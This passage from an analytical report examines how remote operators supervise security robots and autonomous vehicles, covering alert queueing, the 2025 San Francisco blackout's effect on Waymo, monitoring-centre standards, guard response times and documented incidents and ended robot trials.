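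The increases are small, and the staffing levels and deadlines are assumptions. When Siwek and Świetlicka changed how the simulation handled travel and staffing, they still found no stable benefit from the robots, but the results varied widely with the number of lifts. Security robots also differ from delivery robots because they may patrol places that nobody would otherwise check. The mechanism still applies wherever the same people handle both robots and other duties. A guard who walks across a campus to free a stuck robot can't answer a door alarm at the same time, and a supervision ratio based only on remote operators omits that guard.

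### When alerts arrive together

The Erlang C formula depends on alerts arriving independently, so that one robot's alert doesn't help predict when another robot will send one. Srivastava and colleagues make a related assumption, that the evidence from different regions is independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption on a quiet night, when alerts have unrelated causes, such as a contractor propping open a door in Utah and a delivery driver in Ohio.

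The assumption fails when a shared cause sets off alerts at many sites at once. A storm can blow rubbish past many cameras and set off fence sensors across a region. A power cut can turn off lights, release electronic door locks and stop chargers, so the same robots send security alerts and low-battery warnings within minutes of each other. A faulty software update can make every robot in the fleet mistake the same kind of shadow for a person. Cobalt's point that most sites are quiet is true on an average night, but it does not help an operator when many sites need attention at once.

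Suppose half of the 100 robots in the invented centre each send one extra alert in the same minute. The eight operators can clear about 2.7 alerts a minute, so the last of the 50 waits about 18 minutes. Ordinary alerts keep arriving, so the backlog takes more than an hour to clear. An alert about a real burglar ten minutes after the surge would wait behind about 41 others for roughly a quarter of an hour. Yet the 50 extra alerts add only 5% to the total for an eight-hour shift. A manager who put the shift's average alert rate into the Erlang C formula would predict a mean wait of 46 seconds and conclude that the centre had enough staff.

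### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that the outage produced "a concentrated spike" in requests. This created a backlog, and slow answers added to the congestion.

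Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights went out as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, response times grew, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Queueing theory predicts that a system near full capacity will cope for hours and then fail quickly. Nobody outside Waymo can check whether that explains the failure, because the company published neither the number of requests nor the number of agents on duty.

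Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of them, so the total is not a count of unanswered requests. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars when it describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

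Emergency dispatchers also had to queue by phone. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The outage had also raised emergency calls by about 40%, which left dispatchers with less time to wait. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Reports of problem cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so the suspension did not quickly clear the existing problems.

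Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo's account partly supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages, but it had not adjusted them for the larger fleet. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Agents who treat each car as a separate case may answer the requests in an order that frees none of them.

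During a power cut, security robots that stopped to wait for an operator would not jam a city's streets, but they would stop patrolling. If fifty robots were each waiting at a door, most of their routes would be unwatched while lights and locks might also be out of action. Guards, building managers and others would also be calling the control centre for help with the same power cut.

Waymo has since set up an internal warning for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. A security company could copy both, and could also rank alerts by urgency. In the invented centre at 150 alerts an hour, if one alert in ten had priority, those alerts would wait about 20 seconds on average and the rest about 5 minutes 20 seconds. But the robot's software would have to decide which alerts were urgent, and if it mistook a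 burglar for an open door, that alert would be left among the low-priority ones.

Reducing the number of questions also has a drawback. When Waymo sends its cars information about a blackout, the cars make a decision that an agent used to check. If a security company grouped all the door alerts from a blacked-out district into one, an operator could deal with 50 of them in a few minutes and would probably be right about nearly all of them, but might miss a building where somebody had cut the power to get in.

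## How long does it take before help arrives?

Waiting for an operator is only part of the delay between an event and the arrival of someone who can deal with it. The table divides that delay into six stages. EN 50518, the European standard for alarm monitoring centres, limits how long a signal may wait before someone acts on it, and rules in Japan limit how long a guard may take to arrive. The figures for the other stages come from single cases and a simulation.

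| Stage | Time | What a robot changes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches or notices the event | 30 seconds after entry in a case that Cobalt AI describes; more than 45 minutes for the staged intruder at the Caltrans yard | Depends on where the robot happens to be |
| The robot sends an alert | Under half a second in the SafeGuard simulation | Little, since fixed alarms also signal automatically |
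| The alert waits for an operator | EN 50518: 90 seconds for 80% of ordinary alarms, 180 seconds for 98.5% | Nothing, and false alerts lengthen the wait |
| The operator gets oriented and verifies the event | Outside the EN 50518 limit | Can save a guard the trip to check |
| The operator calls the client or the police | Outside the EN 50518 limit | Nothing |
| Someone travels to the site | Japan: 25 minutes, or 30 in some areas; 45 minutes, including the calls, for Cobalt's weekend door | Nothing |

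A robot saves the most time when an alarm is false. Hodgens notes that alarms from fences, door systems and other sensors are often false, and that a robot can check them. Without a robot or a well-placed camera, a guard has to make the whole trip to find out. If the alarm is real, a guard still has to go, and will arrive later if the operator waits for the robot's picture before sending anyone. Sending the guard and the robot together avoids that delay but sends the guard to some false alarms. Hodgens also argues for sending the robot first when an event may be dangerous, to protect the guard. A victim may then have to wait longer for help.

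### How quickly a robot gets there

At its top speed of 3 mph, a K5 covers about 80 metres a minute and needs 3 minutes 44 seconds to reach a door 300 metres away. At the 10 mph that Knightscope plans for the K7, the trip would take 67 seconds. Both times assume the robot travels at full speed along a clear route.

When the robot is on routine patrol, the delay depends on its route. On a 2-kilometre loop, a K5 passes each point every 25 minutes at best. If an event starts at a random moment, the average wait for the next pass is 12.5 minutes, and the robot has a one-in-five chance of passing the right spot during a five-minute break-in. A K7 travelling at a steady 10 mph would pass every 7.5 minutes and have a two-in-three chance. Long-range cameras improve these odds, and stops to recharge reduce them.

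Avi Wolf, the owner of the Atlanta apartment complex whose robot dog is operated from Bogotá, told FOX 5 Atlanta that the robot "can move anywhere on the property in 60 seconds". This is plausible if the site is compact or the robot is faster than a K5, which would cover only 80 metres in that time. But the claim comes from the owner, without a timed test, and it excludes the time the operator needs to notice something on a fixed camera and send the robot.

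### When the connection slows or drops

Everything an operator does depends on the robot's connection to the control centre. On a slow connection, the picture may freeze or lose detail, and the operator's voice may reach the loudspeaker late. With a one-second lag, a K5 at top speed has moved 1.3 metres by the time the operator sees the picture, and a K7 at 10 mph would have moved 4.5 metres. Stopping the robot before steering it through a tight space is safer but takes longer.

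If the connection drops completely, a robot with its own map and lidar can in principle keep patrolling and store its video. But operators can't question a stranger through it, and an intruder it films may go unnoticed until the video reaches the centre. Whether a robot carries on, stops or returns to its charger depends on how its maker programmed it. Clients should get this behaviour confirmed in writing, then test it by cutting the connection during a patrol.

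Somebody in the control centre also has to notice that the robot has gone silent. Fixed alarm systems use polling, in which the alarm and the centre exchange regular status messages, so a missing message reveals a fault. *Interpretation document Monitoring and Alarm Receiving Centers & Alarm Transmission Service Providers* (2023), from the certification company Kiwa, explains the European requirements. The highest grade of connection has two separate paths, and the system must report the loss of the main path within 90 seconds and the loss of both within three minutes. Kiwa suggests that the centre then contact the client within another 90 seconds, by phone and by automatic message, because the cause may be an attack. If both paths are lost, the client may still not hear for four and a half minutes, which could be long enough for a quick thief to finish and start leaving.

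A moving robot is harder to monitor this way. If it loses its signal behind the same steel building on every round, operators will soon stop taking the warnings seriously. But if the centre ignores the first five minutes of silence, a thief who jams the signal gets five minutes before anyone reacts. A map of known dead spots would help, because operators could then treat silence anywhere else as suspicious. For fixed systems, Kiwa allows software to handle burglar and video alarms automatically, but not the loss of both connections.

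### What the monitoring standards require

The British certification body National Security Inspectorate sets out the time limits of EN 50518 in its bulletin *Publication of BS EN 50518:2019* (2019). For fires, hold-ups and other alarms that the contract ranks as most urgent, the centre must act within 30 seconds on 80% of signals and within 60 seconds on 98.5%. For all other alarms, the limits are 90 and 180 seconds. Kiwa puts burglar alarms and video detection in the group with the longer limits.

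The response time runs from when the signal leaves the centre's receiver to the first action by an operator or the centre's software. Kiwa interprets this to mean that the action can be the alarm appearing on an operator's monitor, and that the time needed to finish handling the alarm doesn't count. A centre could therefore meet the limit even if its operators took ten minutes to work out what they were looking at. The centre can also exclude any agreed waiting period in which a client may cancel a false alarm.

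Centres must meet these percentages over twelve months, so good nights can offset very bad ones. The hypothetical control centre with 100 robots receives about 960 alerts in an eight-hour night, or 350,000 a year. It may take more than three minutes over 1.5% of them, or about 5,250. It could be that late with every alert on five stormy nights and still comply, provided it was almost always on time during the rest of the year.

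With eight operators, however, the same centre would fail to meet EN 50518 on ordinary nights. By the Erlang C formula, 13% of alerts would wait more than 90 seconds, which the standard allows, but almost 5% would wait more than 180 seconds, over three times the share allowed. With a ninth operator, 1% would wait that long. The standard also requires a written plan for sudden increases in alarms, for example in bad weather, and at least two operators on duty unless a second centre provides cover.

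The scope of the 2019 edition covers messages from safety and security systems "such as, but not limited to" intruder alarms, access control and video surveillance. It doesn't mention robots, but a certifier could reasonably include a robot's video alerts. These would probably belong in the slower group unless the contract ranked them higher. BSI's *Monitoring and alarm receiving centre*, a sales page from the British standards body, lists the current edition as BS EN 50518:2019+A1:2023, so clients should check the amended text too.

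In the United States, many monitoring centres follow UL 827, a standard for central stations. A client whose provider advertises UL 827 certification should ask which handling times apply, and whether they cover a robot's alerts as well as fixed alarms.

### Getting a guard to the site

In Japan, *Rules on Standards for the Rapid-Response Systems of Electronic Security Companies* (Public Safety Commission of Yamaguchi Prefecture, 1983) requires alarm companies to position guards and vehicles so that a guard can reach the site within 25 minutes of the signal, or 30 minutes in listed areas. Toyama Prefecture's Public Safety Commission (2005) sets the same limits in similarly named rules. Both prefectures exempt some remote sites where the company can ask a manager who lives nearby to check. South Korea reportedly has a 25-minute limit too, but that figure is unconfirmed.

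The Japanese rules require companies to be able to send a guard in time, but they don't record how often guards arrive in time. Neither prefecture's rules mention robots. They apply when a company's base station receives information about a theft or similar event, which could include a robot's alert. Sending a robot would not satisfy the time limit, however quickly it arrived, because the rules require a guard.

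Guards are also hard to recruit in Japan. In its *Plan to Promote Labour-Saving Investment*, the National Police Agency (2025) reports 6.7 job openings per applicant in the security industry in September 2025, compared with 1.1 across all occupations. More than a third of guards are 65 or older. The agency promotes security robots to save labour. If robots take over patrols, guards have more time to answer alarms. But a company that uses robots to employ fewer guards may struggle to meet the 25-minute limit, because each remaining guard has a larger area to cover.

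### Why police want a witness

Police have the same base-rate problem as operators. If, for illustration, 2% of alarms come from real break-ins and each call takes a patrol 20 minutes, patrols spend almost 17 hours answering alarms for every real break-in. If 90% of alarms were false, which is Knightscope's figure for noise among alerts from older systems, patrols would still spend more than three hours per real break-in.

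Some American police forces therefore use verified response, sending officers only after someone has confirmed signs of a crime. Under another policy, "broadcast and file", a dispatcher announces an unverified alarm over the radio, and any nearby officer can choose to check it. According to an undated comment on IPVM, a website about video surveillance, even forces with the strictest policies give high priority to threats that someone witnesses remotely, including when a private monitoring company makes the call. The comment is weak evidence for any particular city, so clients should ask their local force.

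In Japan, a notice from Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department (1993), *On Immediate Reports from Electronic Security Companies*, provides for alarm companies to call the police before a guard has checked the site. It cites the growing speed and geographical spread of crime. The companies must still check the site. The drawback is more false reports. *On Setting Criteria for Reports to the Police from Electronic Security Companies* (Hiroshima Prefectural Police, 1989) warned that poor handling of such reports could produce many false ones and hinder police work.

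In Britain, how quickly the police respond may also depend on the monitoring centre's certification. BSI expects the police to make EN 50518 mandatory for centres that want an immediate response to their alarms. BSI sells the standard, so a client should check the police's current policy before relying on this prediction.

American monitoring centres can use a common scale, ANSI/TMA-AVS-01, to tell emergency dispatchers how serious a burglar alarm is. *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024), a draft revision by the trade body The Monitoring Association, sets out the procedure. The table applies the scale's five levels to the side door of the office building at 2 a.m., assuming the door also has an alarm.

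| Level | Meaning | At the side door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No call to the police | The facility manager confirms that the person inside is a contractor |
| 1 | Call with little or no further information | The door alarm goes off and no camera covers the corridor |
| 2 | Someone is present, or very probably present, with unknown intent | The robot's video shows a stranger |
| 3 | Threat to property | The video shows a broken lock |
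| 4 | Threat to life | The stranger threatens a cleaner with a knife |

Every burglar alarm starts at Level 1 and moves up or down as evidence comes in. The level also affects how soon the centre calls the police. At Levels 1 and 2, operators first try to confirm the alarm by calling the client. At Level 3, they may skip those calls if local rules and the site's instructions allow it, and at Level 4 they call the emergency dispatcher immediately. Live video of a broken lock may therefore save time otherwise spent on unanswered calls and give the police a reason to hurry.

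The draft doesn't mention robots. It defines a burglar alarm as a signal that a sensor has detected an entry while the system is armed, so a K5's alert about a man in an open car park doesn't qualify. But a robot sent to check a door alarm could supply the evidence for a higher level, since the draft allows video, audio and lidar as evidence.

An operator can also assign the wrong level. Centres must check a sample of their decisions at least every 90 days, but they have to correct the problem only if accuracy falls below 80%. The levels also help only if the police use them, and The Monitoring Association's *TMA-AVS-01 Standard for Public Safety* urges emergency call centres to adopt them. The association's page *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* lists nine certified monitoring companies, including ADT and SimpliSafe, but not Asylon, Cobalt, Knightscope or Alert 360.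 Operators at these four companies can still tell a dispatcher what they see.

### An intruder who stays five minutes

Suppose a burglar forces the side door of an office building and leaves after five minutes. The operator opens the alert after 90 seconds, takes a minute to verify what the robot shows, then speaks to the burglar through the loudspeaker. Calling an on-site guard takes another minute, and the guard takes four minutes to reach the door. The 90 seconds is the EN 50518 limit for 80% of ordinary alarms, and the other times are assumptions.

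The table compares three situations. In one, a K5 is close by and notices the burglar after 30 seconds. In the other two, the door has an alarm and the K5 is 300 metres away. Software sends the robot immediately in one of these, and the operator sends it when they open the alarm in the other. Times are in minutes and seconds after the break-in.

| | K5 close by | Software sends K5 | Operator sends K5 |
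|---|---|---|---|
| Operator opens the alert or alarm | 2:00 | 1:30 | 1:30 |
| K5 is at the scene | 0:30 | 3:44 | 5:14 |
| Operator speaks to the burglar | 3:00 | 4:44 | Too late |
| Burglar leaves, if nothing stops the theft | 5:00 | 5:00 | 5:00 |
| Guard on site reaches the door | 8:00 | 9:44 | 11:14 |
| Guard from outside arrives, at the Japanese limit | 25:30 | 25:00 | 25:00 |

No guard arrives in time in any of these situations. The operator can speak to the burglar two minutes before the burglar leaves if the K5 is already close by, or 16 seconds before if software sends the robot. If the operator has to send the K5, it arrives 14 seconds after the burglar has left. A K7 travelling at 10 mph would arrive after 2 minutes 37 seconds, early enough for the operator to speak to the burglar a minute later.

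A slower operator would delay the warning only in some cases. If the operator took three minutes to open the alarm, the spoken warning would still come at 4:44 when software sends the K5, because the robot would already be on its way. If the K5 were close by, the warning would come at 4:30 instead of 3:00.

Whether the guard arrives in time to catch a burglar depends largely on how long the burglary lasts. A thief who spends half an hour stripping copper cable would still be there when a guard arrived from outside. A five-minute theft would be over by then, but the guard can still secure the door, and the robot's video may help the police identify the burglar.

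### A smouldering fire

A slow fire gives a remote service much more time to respond. Suppose a faulty battery in a storeroom smoulders for an hour before it bursts into flames, and a robot with a thermal camera passes every 25 minutes. If the battery starts to smoulder just after the robot passes, the robot returns 25 minutes later. The operator opens the alert after 30 seconds, then takes a minute to verify it and another to call the fire service. The fire crew arrives ten minutes later. The hour and the crew's travel time are assumptions.

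| Minutes and seconds after smouldering begins | Robot notices on its first pass | Robot notices on its second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Robot sends an alert | 25:00 | 50:00 |
| Operator opens the alert | 25:30 | 50:30 |
| Operator has called the fire service | 27:30 | 52:30 |
| Fire crew arrives | 37:30 | 62:30 |
| Battery bursts into flames | 60:00 | 60:00 |

For slow fires, reliable detection matters far more than a fast control centre. If the robot detects the heat on its first pass, the crew arrives more than 20 minutes before the flames. If it misses the heat on that pass, the crew arrives 25 minutes later, which is too late. An operator who took 180 seconds to open the alert instead of 30 would delay the crew by only two and a half minutes.

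The 30-second limit also depends on the contract. Kiwa puts signals from fire detection systems in the most urgent group, but a thermal camera's alert could count as video detection, which has limits of 90 and 180 seconds. The client would have to agree with the centre that heat alerts have top priority.

A robot is a poor substitute for smoke detectors, which monitor a room all the time. Its thermal images can show the fire crew where the heat is, and it may detect an overheating battery before there is enough smoke to set off a detector. If the fire starts with open flames, there is no hour of warning, and even one missed pass could be disastrous.

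### When a voice is enough, and when it isn't

An incident can end before anyone arrives. Cobalt AI describes how a non-employee tried to get onto the main floor of a technology company's San Francisco headquarters one night. A robot detected the visitor within 30 seconds of entry and asked for a badge. The visitor had none, so a remote specialist spoke to them and established that they were not authorised to be there. In Cobalt's account, the intruder then turned round, and the robot and specialist escorted them out without help from guards or police.

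Like Cobalt's other stories, this one is promotional, and the intruder was willing to leave. But there are other reasons to think a quick warning can help. An employee who has left a door open can shut it when asked, and a thief who hears a live voice has reason to think the police are coming. In the five-minute burglary, a warning three minutes in could stop the burglar from taking anything more in the last two minutes.

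A voice warning works less well on someone who is drunk, armed or determined, or who knows that the nearest guard is 25 minutes away. Regular thieves may also learn to ignore the voice if nobody ever follows it up. The warning depends partly on guards or police arriving often enough to make it believable.

In a medical emergency, talking to the patient may not help. Someone in cardiac arrest, for example, needs a person to give chest compressions and use a defibrillator. The robot at the Kuala Lumpur bus terminal can carry a defibrillator, but someone nearby has to use it. An operator can call an ambulance, direct its crew through the building and ask bystanders to help, but an empty site has no one to ask. An emergency button on the robot helps only if someone answers the call. EN 50518 excludes medical alarms, so clients cannot rely on its time limits for them.

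During an assault, the operator can sound the robot's alarm, warn the attacker that the police are coming and keep the camera on the scene. This may frighten the attacker off. The operator can also call the police without first trying to reach the client, because a witnessed threat to life is Level 4 on the American scale. If the attacker doesn't leave, the victim still has to wait for someone to arrive. Where people work alone at night, replacing the guard with a robot may remove the only person who could have reached them within a minute or two.

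## What has happened at sites that use these robots?

Detailed accounts of real incidents are scarce. Most accounts of success come from the company that sold the robot or from a satisfied client, while reporters and public bodies have documented most of the failures. These cases show how the service worked or failed on a particular occasion, but not how often it does either.

### An intruder with bolt cutters, and several small fires

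On 24 December 2023, a DroneDog patrolling a utility yard in California rounded a container and found a woman with bolt cutters who had cut through the perimeter fence and was trying to get in. ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out* quotes Asylon's co-founder, Brent McLaughlin, on what happened next. The woman yelled at the robot, crawled through the hole and threw rocks at it. She tried to push it over and chased it, then turned to some spools of copper cable. Meanwhile, the operator watching the robot's video alerted the guards on site, who began to respond. The woman fled without the cable.

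The robot found her at the fence and seems to have kept her busy while the guards were coming. McLaughlin gives no times, so it is unclear how close the guards were when she left, or whether she left because of them. He puts the saving at $10,000 to $20,000, depending on how much cable was there, but one person might not have been able to carry it all away. The result also depended on having guards at the yard. If the nearest guard had been 25 minutes away, she might have had time to attack the robot and still take some cable.

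At Citizens Bank in Rhode Island, the DroneDog has found fires in the mulch around the campus "on several occasions", according to Derek Lemire, who manages the bank's physical security systems. He told Security Management a cigarette end can set mulch alight, and damp mulch can heat up until it ignites by itself. Bank staff put out most of the fires and called the fire department to a larger one.

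Patrol robots are suited to detecting these fires because the fires start slowly and outdoors, where smoke detectors are little use. However, Lemire gives no dates or response times, and some of the fires might have gone out by themselves, or a guard might have noticed them anyway.

Thieves sometimes leave before guards or police arrive. McLaughlin also describes an Asylon drone that found two people apparently robbing a train beside a client's fence. The pilot called the client's security staff and the police. The two people left in a white car, but Asylon's footage gave the police more information for their investigation.

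### The arrest at Columbia Crest

Police have confirmed part of a reported success at Columbia Crest, an affordable-housing complex in Atlanta, on the night of 21 to 22 May 2026, but news reports disagree about how much the robots did on their own. According to Robotics and Automation News, which relays a report by the broadcaster Atlanta News First, security cameras filmed two suspects entering the parking garage and the robots then "responded automatically". One robot followed the suspects as they fled, and another alerted the police. Officers caught one suspect as he ran, and the robots tracked the other to the rubbish compactor.

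Bryan Dinner, Undaunted's chief executive, gave WSB-TV a different account. He said his staff called the police and deployed the robots, which he described as "controlled by humans". Hoodline's *Robot Dogs Run Down Car Thief at West Midtown's Columbia Crest* (2026), a summary written with AI assistance, contains both the claim that one of the robots alerted the police and the claim that Undaunted notified them. Both can be true if an operator made the call while working with the robot. This reading is more likely because Dinner presents human control as a selling point and the police spoke to an operator.

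The Atlanta police, who have no commercial interest in the robots, describe a smaller event. Officers went to the complex at about 3:40 a.m. on 22 May after reports of a suspicious person. While there, they spoke with the operator of a robot dog and confirmed the suspect's identity. They later released the suspect, who was 15, to a legal guardian. Dinner told Urbanize Atlanta that the police quickly arrested both suspects and that a robot had led them to the compactor, but the police statement mentions only one suspect. By Dinner's own account, the thieves had already got into at least one car.

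The operator clearly helped the officers, but it is harder to say whether the arrest needed a robot, because the fixed cameras had already shown the break-in. The robots may have helped most by following the suspects out of the cameras' view. Laurel Hart, of the company that manages the complex, told Atlanta News First that the robots can go behind bushes and into other areas that its monitoring doesn't generally reach.

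### A button that brought no help

In 2019, a fight broke out in the car park of Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, California, where a K5 with the word "POLICE" on its body was on patrol. Cogo Guebara went up to the robot and pressed its emergency button. "It just kept ringing and ringing, and I kept pushing and pushing," she told NBC News, as quoted by IFLScience. The robot told her to step out of the way, then continued on its route, stopping now and then to tell people to keep the park clean. Another witness, Rudy Espericuta, phoned the police. According to Gizmodo, a woman involved in the fight left on a stretcher 15 minutes later with a bleeding cut on her head.

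The city's police chief, Cosme Lozano, told NBC News that the robot was not yet fully working, autoevolution reports. The ringing suggests that the button placed a call that nobody answered, but it is unclear where the call went. The city had put the robot in a public park before its button reliably reached someone who could help.

Guebara lost time at the robot that she could have spent on the phone, so having the robot there may have been worse than having no robot. Monitoring its battery and position would not have revealed the problem, because the robot was following its planned route. A client can find such a fault by pressing the button at different hours before the robot goes on duty, and can keep the button covered until somebody answers every test press.

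Knightscope's robots have also had accidents. 404 Media reports that in 2016 one of them rolled over a 16-month-old boy's foot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley. The company said the robot had veered to avoid the child, who then ran backwards into it. In 2017, another fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C.

### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

The false gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, came from fixed cameras, not a robot. It is included here because public bodies have documented how the alert passed from person to person, in far more detail than any robot company appears to have published about a failed alert. Omnilert's software searches the school system's video for objects that look like guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting for a lift home with a bag of crisps. Baltimore County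 Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
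| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers, some with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched Allen and three friends and found no weapon. The four students sued in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that, according to their complaint, the software assigned the alert 90% confidence and Omnilert's reviewers approved the image before sending it on. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the school system's reviewers corrected both the software and Omnilert's reviewers within about two minutes.

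But the principal didn't know that they had cancelled the alert. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the case, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The notification went to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text about the cancellation. She noticed that text only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds.

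According to the complaint, the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police. A screenshot still shows a possible gun after the reviewers have ruled one out, so the officers on their way to the school needed somebody to tell them the alert had been cancelled, and nobody did. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

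Omnilert said in response to the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. One way to do this is to make every link open the alert's current status instead of a saved picture. A police dispatcher could also check with the reviewers before sending armed officers. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages and that the school system review how many people receive alerts. A security robot's client would face the same risk if its staff, an outside analyst and the police all received an alert at once but only one of them was responsible for checking it.

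Baltimore County staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, as the Banner reports from the investigation. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes this as a false-positive rate of 99%. That goes further than the Banner's wording, because some alerts might show a real object, such as a toy gun, that staff can deal with themselves. The students' lawyer puts the number of false positives at 12 a day. At that rate, a hand-off could fail 12 times a day, even though each of the school system's 9,500 cameras would produce a false positive only about once every 26 months on average.

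### Public trials that ended

New York's trial was cheap only if the cost of the people around the robot is excluded. In April 2023 the city announced that a K5 would patrol the Times Square subway station for seven months, at first with a human partner, according to Fortune (2023). Police1 reports that, in practice, two police officers had to accompany it at all times. The mayor, Eric Adams, suggested that the officers were there to prevent vandalism and that the robot would work alone after the trial. Instead, the robot was out of use by 2 February 2024, when WABC's *NYPD security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station* (2024) reported that it had completed its test.

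The lease cost about $12,250, or $9 an hour, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. That roughly fits the planned midnight to 6 a.m. shift over seven months, or about 1,280 hours. 404 Media cites official figures that put average pay at about $40,000 a year for a private guard and $80,000 for a police officer. At that rate, two officers would cost about $77 an hour in pay alone, more than eight times the rental. Pay in New York will differ from the national average, but the officers clearly cost far more than the robot. Popular Science reported that it was unclear how often the robot patrolled or whether it affected crime.

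San Antonio International Airport wanted its robot for a narrower purpose, checking alarms from doors in a secure area, which made the robot easier to judge. In February 2024 the city council voted 7–3 for a contract worth $109,000 over five years, starting with a one-year subscription for $21,000, according to KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound ‘autonomous security robot’* (2024). That September, Knightscope announced on Business Wire that the airport had received its K5 and that the robot would make staff more efficient at responding to alarms. After testing the robot for a month, the airport decided against the lease. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the robot responded slowly to door alarms and had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way. The airport doesn't appear to have published the number of alarms or the robot's response times, so other buyers can't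 tell how serious the problems were.

Dublin, Ohio, kept its K5 much longer but measured little. Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, reports that the robot patrolled a parking garage from 25 July 2025 until the city ended the trial on 12 May 2026. It identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. The city had paid $128,080 for two robots for a year, but it never deployed the second and expected a refund of $60,532. The remaining $67,548 is about $232 per day of the trial.

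As at the Caltrans yard, a record of few or no incidents could mean that the robot deterred crime, that it missed crimes, or that there was no crime to deter. To tell these apart, Dublin would have needed crime reports from the garage from before and during the trial. The robot had a button for reaching dispatchers, so the city could have counted how often people used it. Fox News reports that the city collected no other performance measures. The city also fitted gate arms and mirrors at the garage, so a fall in crime would have had several possible causes.

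The robots' effect was also unclear in Salem, Oregon, where three robots from the Oregon company Daxbot patrolled a downtown parking garage for three months to deter trespassing. The trial ended in April 2026, and the city said it had no more funding for the robots. Police sergeant Trevor Morrison told 404 Media that complaints about the garage were "drastically down" since the robots left, but he could not tell whether traffic-calming devices or a lasting effect of the patrols was responsible. If complaints had fallen during the trial, Daxbot could have cited the drop as evidence that its robots worked.

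### Do the robots reduce crime?

Knightscope has claimed on its website that its technologies are "known to be effective at reducing crime", as Popular Science notes. The public evidence for such claims is mainly statements by clients about individual sites.

Lemire of Citizens Bank told Security Management that the bank's campus had gone almost seven years without a major incident, a car break-in or a stolen catalytic converter. He credits the visible robots and drones with deterring criminals. But the bank only began looking for replacements for its earlier robots in 2022, so the quiet period started well before Asylon's robots arrived. The campus was built in 2018, so it has no long record from before the robots for comparison. It also has guards, and the period includes the pandemic, when many offices had fewer parked cars for thieves to target.

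Even seven years without a break-in can be luck. A campus that averages one car break-in every five years has about a 25% chance of going seven years without one. Lemire doesn't compare this campus with a similar one that has no robots, which would help to show whether its record was unusual.

The Atlanta occupancy figure is even weaker evidence. Carlos Cabello, who manages an apartment complex with an Undaunted robot, told WSB-TV (2026) that it was 99.5% occupied, with one apartment vacant, and that this "has been steady". That implies about 200 apartments, so one more vacancy would lower the figure by half a percentage point. Cabello gave no occupancy rate from before the robot arrived. The complex also uses traditional security, and rents and the local housing market affect occupancy too. IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* reported that occupancy had "surged" to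 99.5%, but Cabello did not say this in the WSB-TV report.

Cabello's description of the car park is more relevant to crime. He said people used to gather there after hours to sell drugs and break into cars. A resident now feels safer and hears no gunshots. People who live and work at the complex would probably notice a large change, but they can't easily tell how much of it came from the robot. Neither Cabello nor the resident gave any numbers.

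The timing of a purchase can also make a robot look effective. At GE Lofts in Atlanta, six men, some of them armed, went through the cars in the car park one November. Residents chose robot dogs in January, according to FOX 5 Atlanta. Buyers often act after an unusually bad month, and the next months are likely to be better whatever they buy. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and anyone who simply compared thefts before and after the robots arrived would mistake it for an effect of the robots.

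Security-robot companies rarely mention clients who gave up on the robots in their sales material. Asylon, for example, can cite Citizens Bank, which has renewed its contract for three years. Proof News, a nonprofit outlet that published its findings with 404 Media, searched news articles and contacted contract holders. It found at least 21 security-robot deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended.

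That is 62%, but it isn't a failure rate, because the count leaves out many private sites that never made the news. Undaunted alone has reportedly put robots at more than three dozen properties around Atlanta. A contract can also end for lack of money, as in Salem, and a continuing contract shows only that the client wants to keep the robot.

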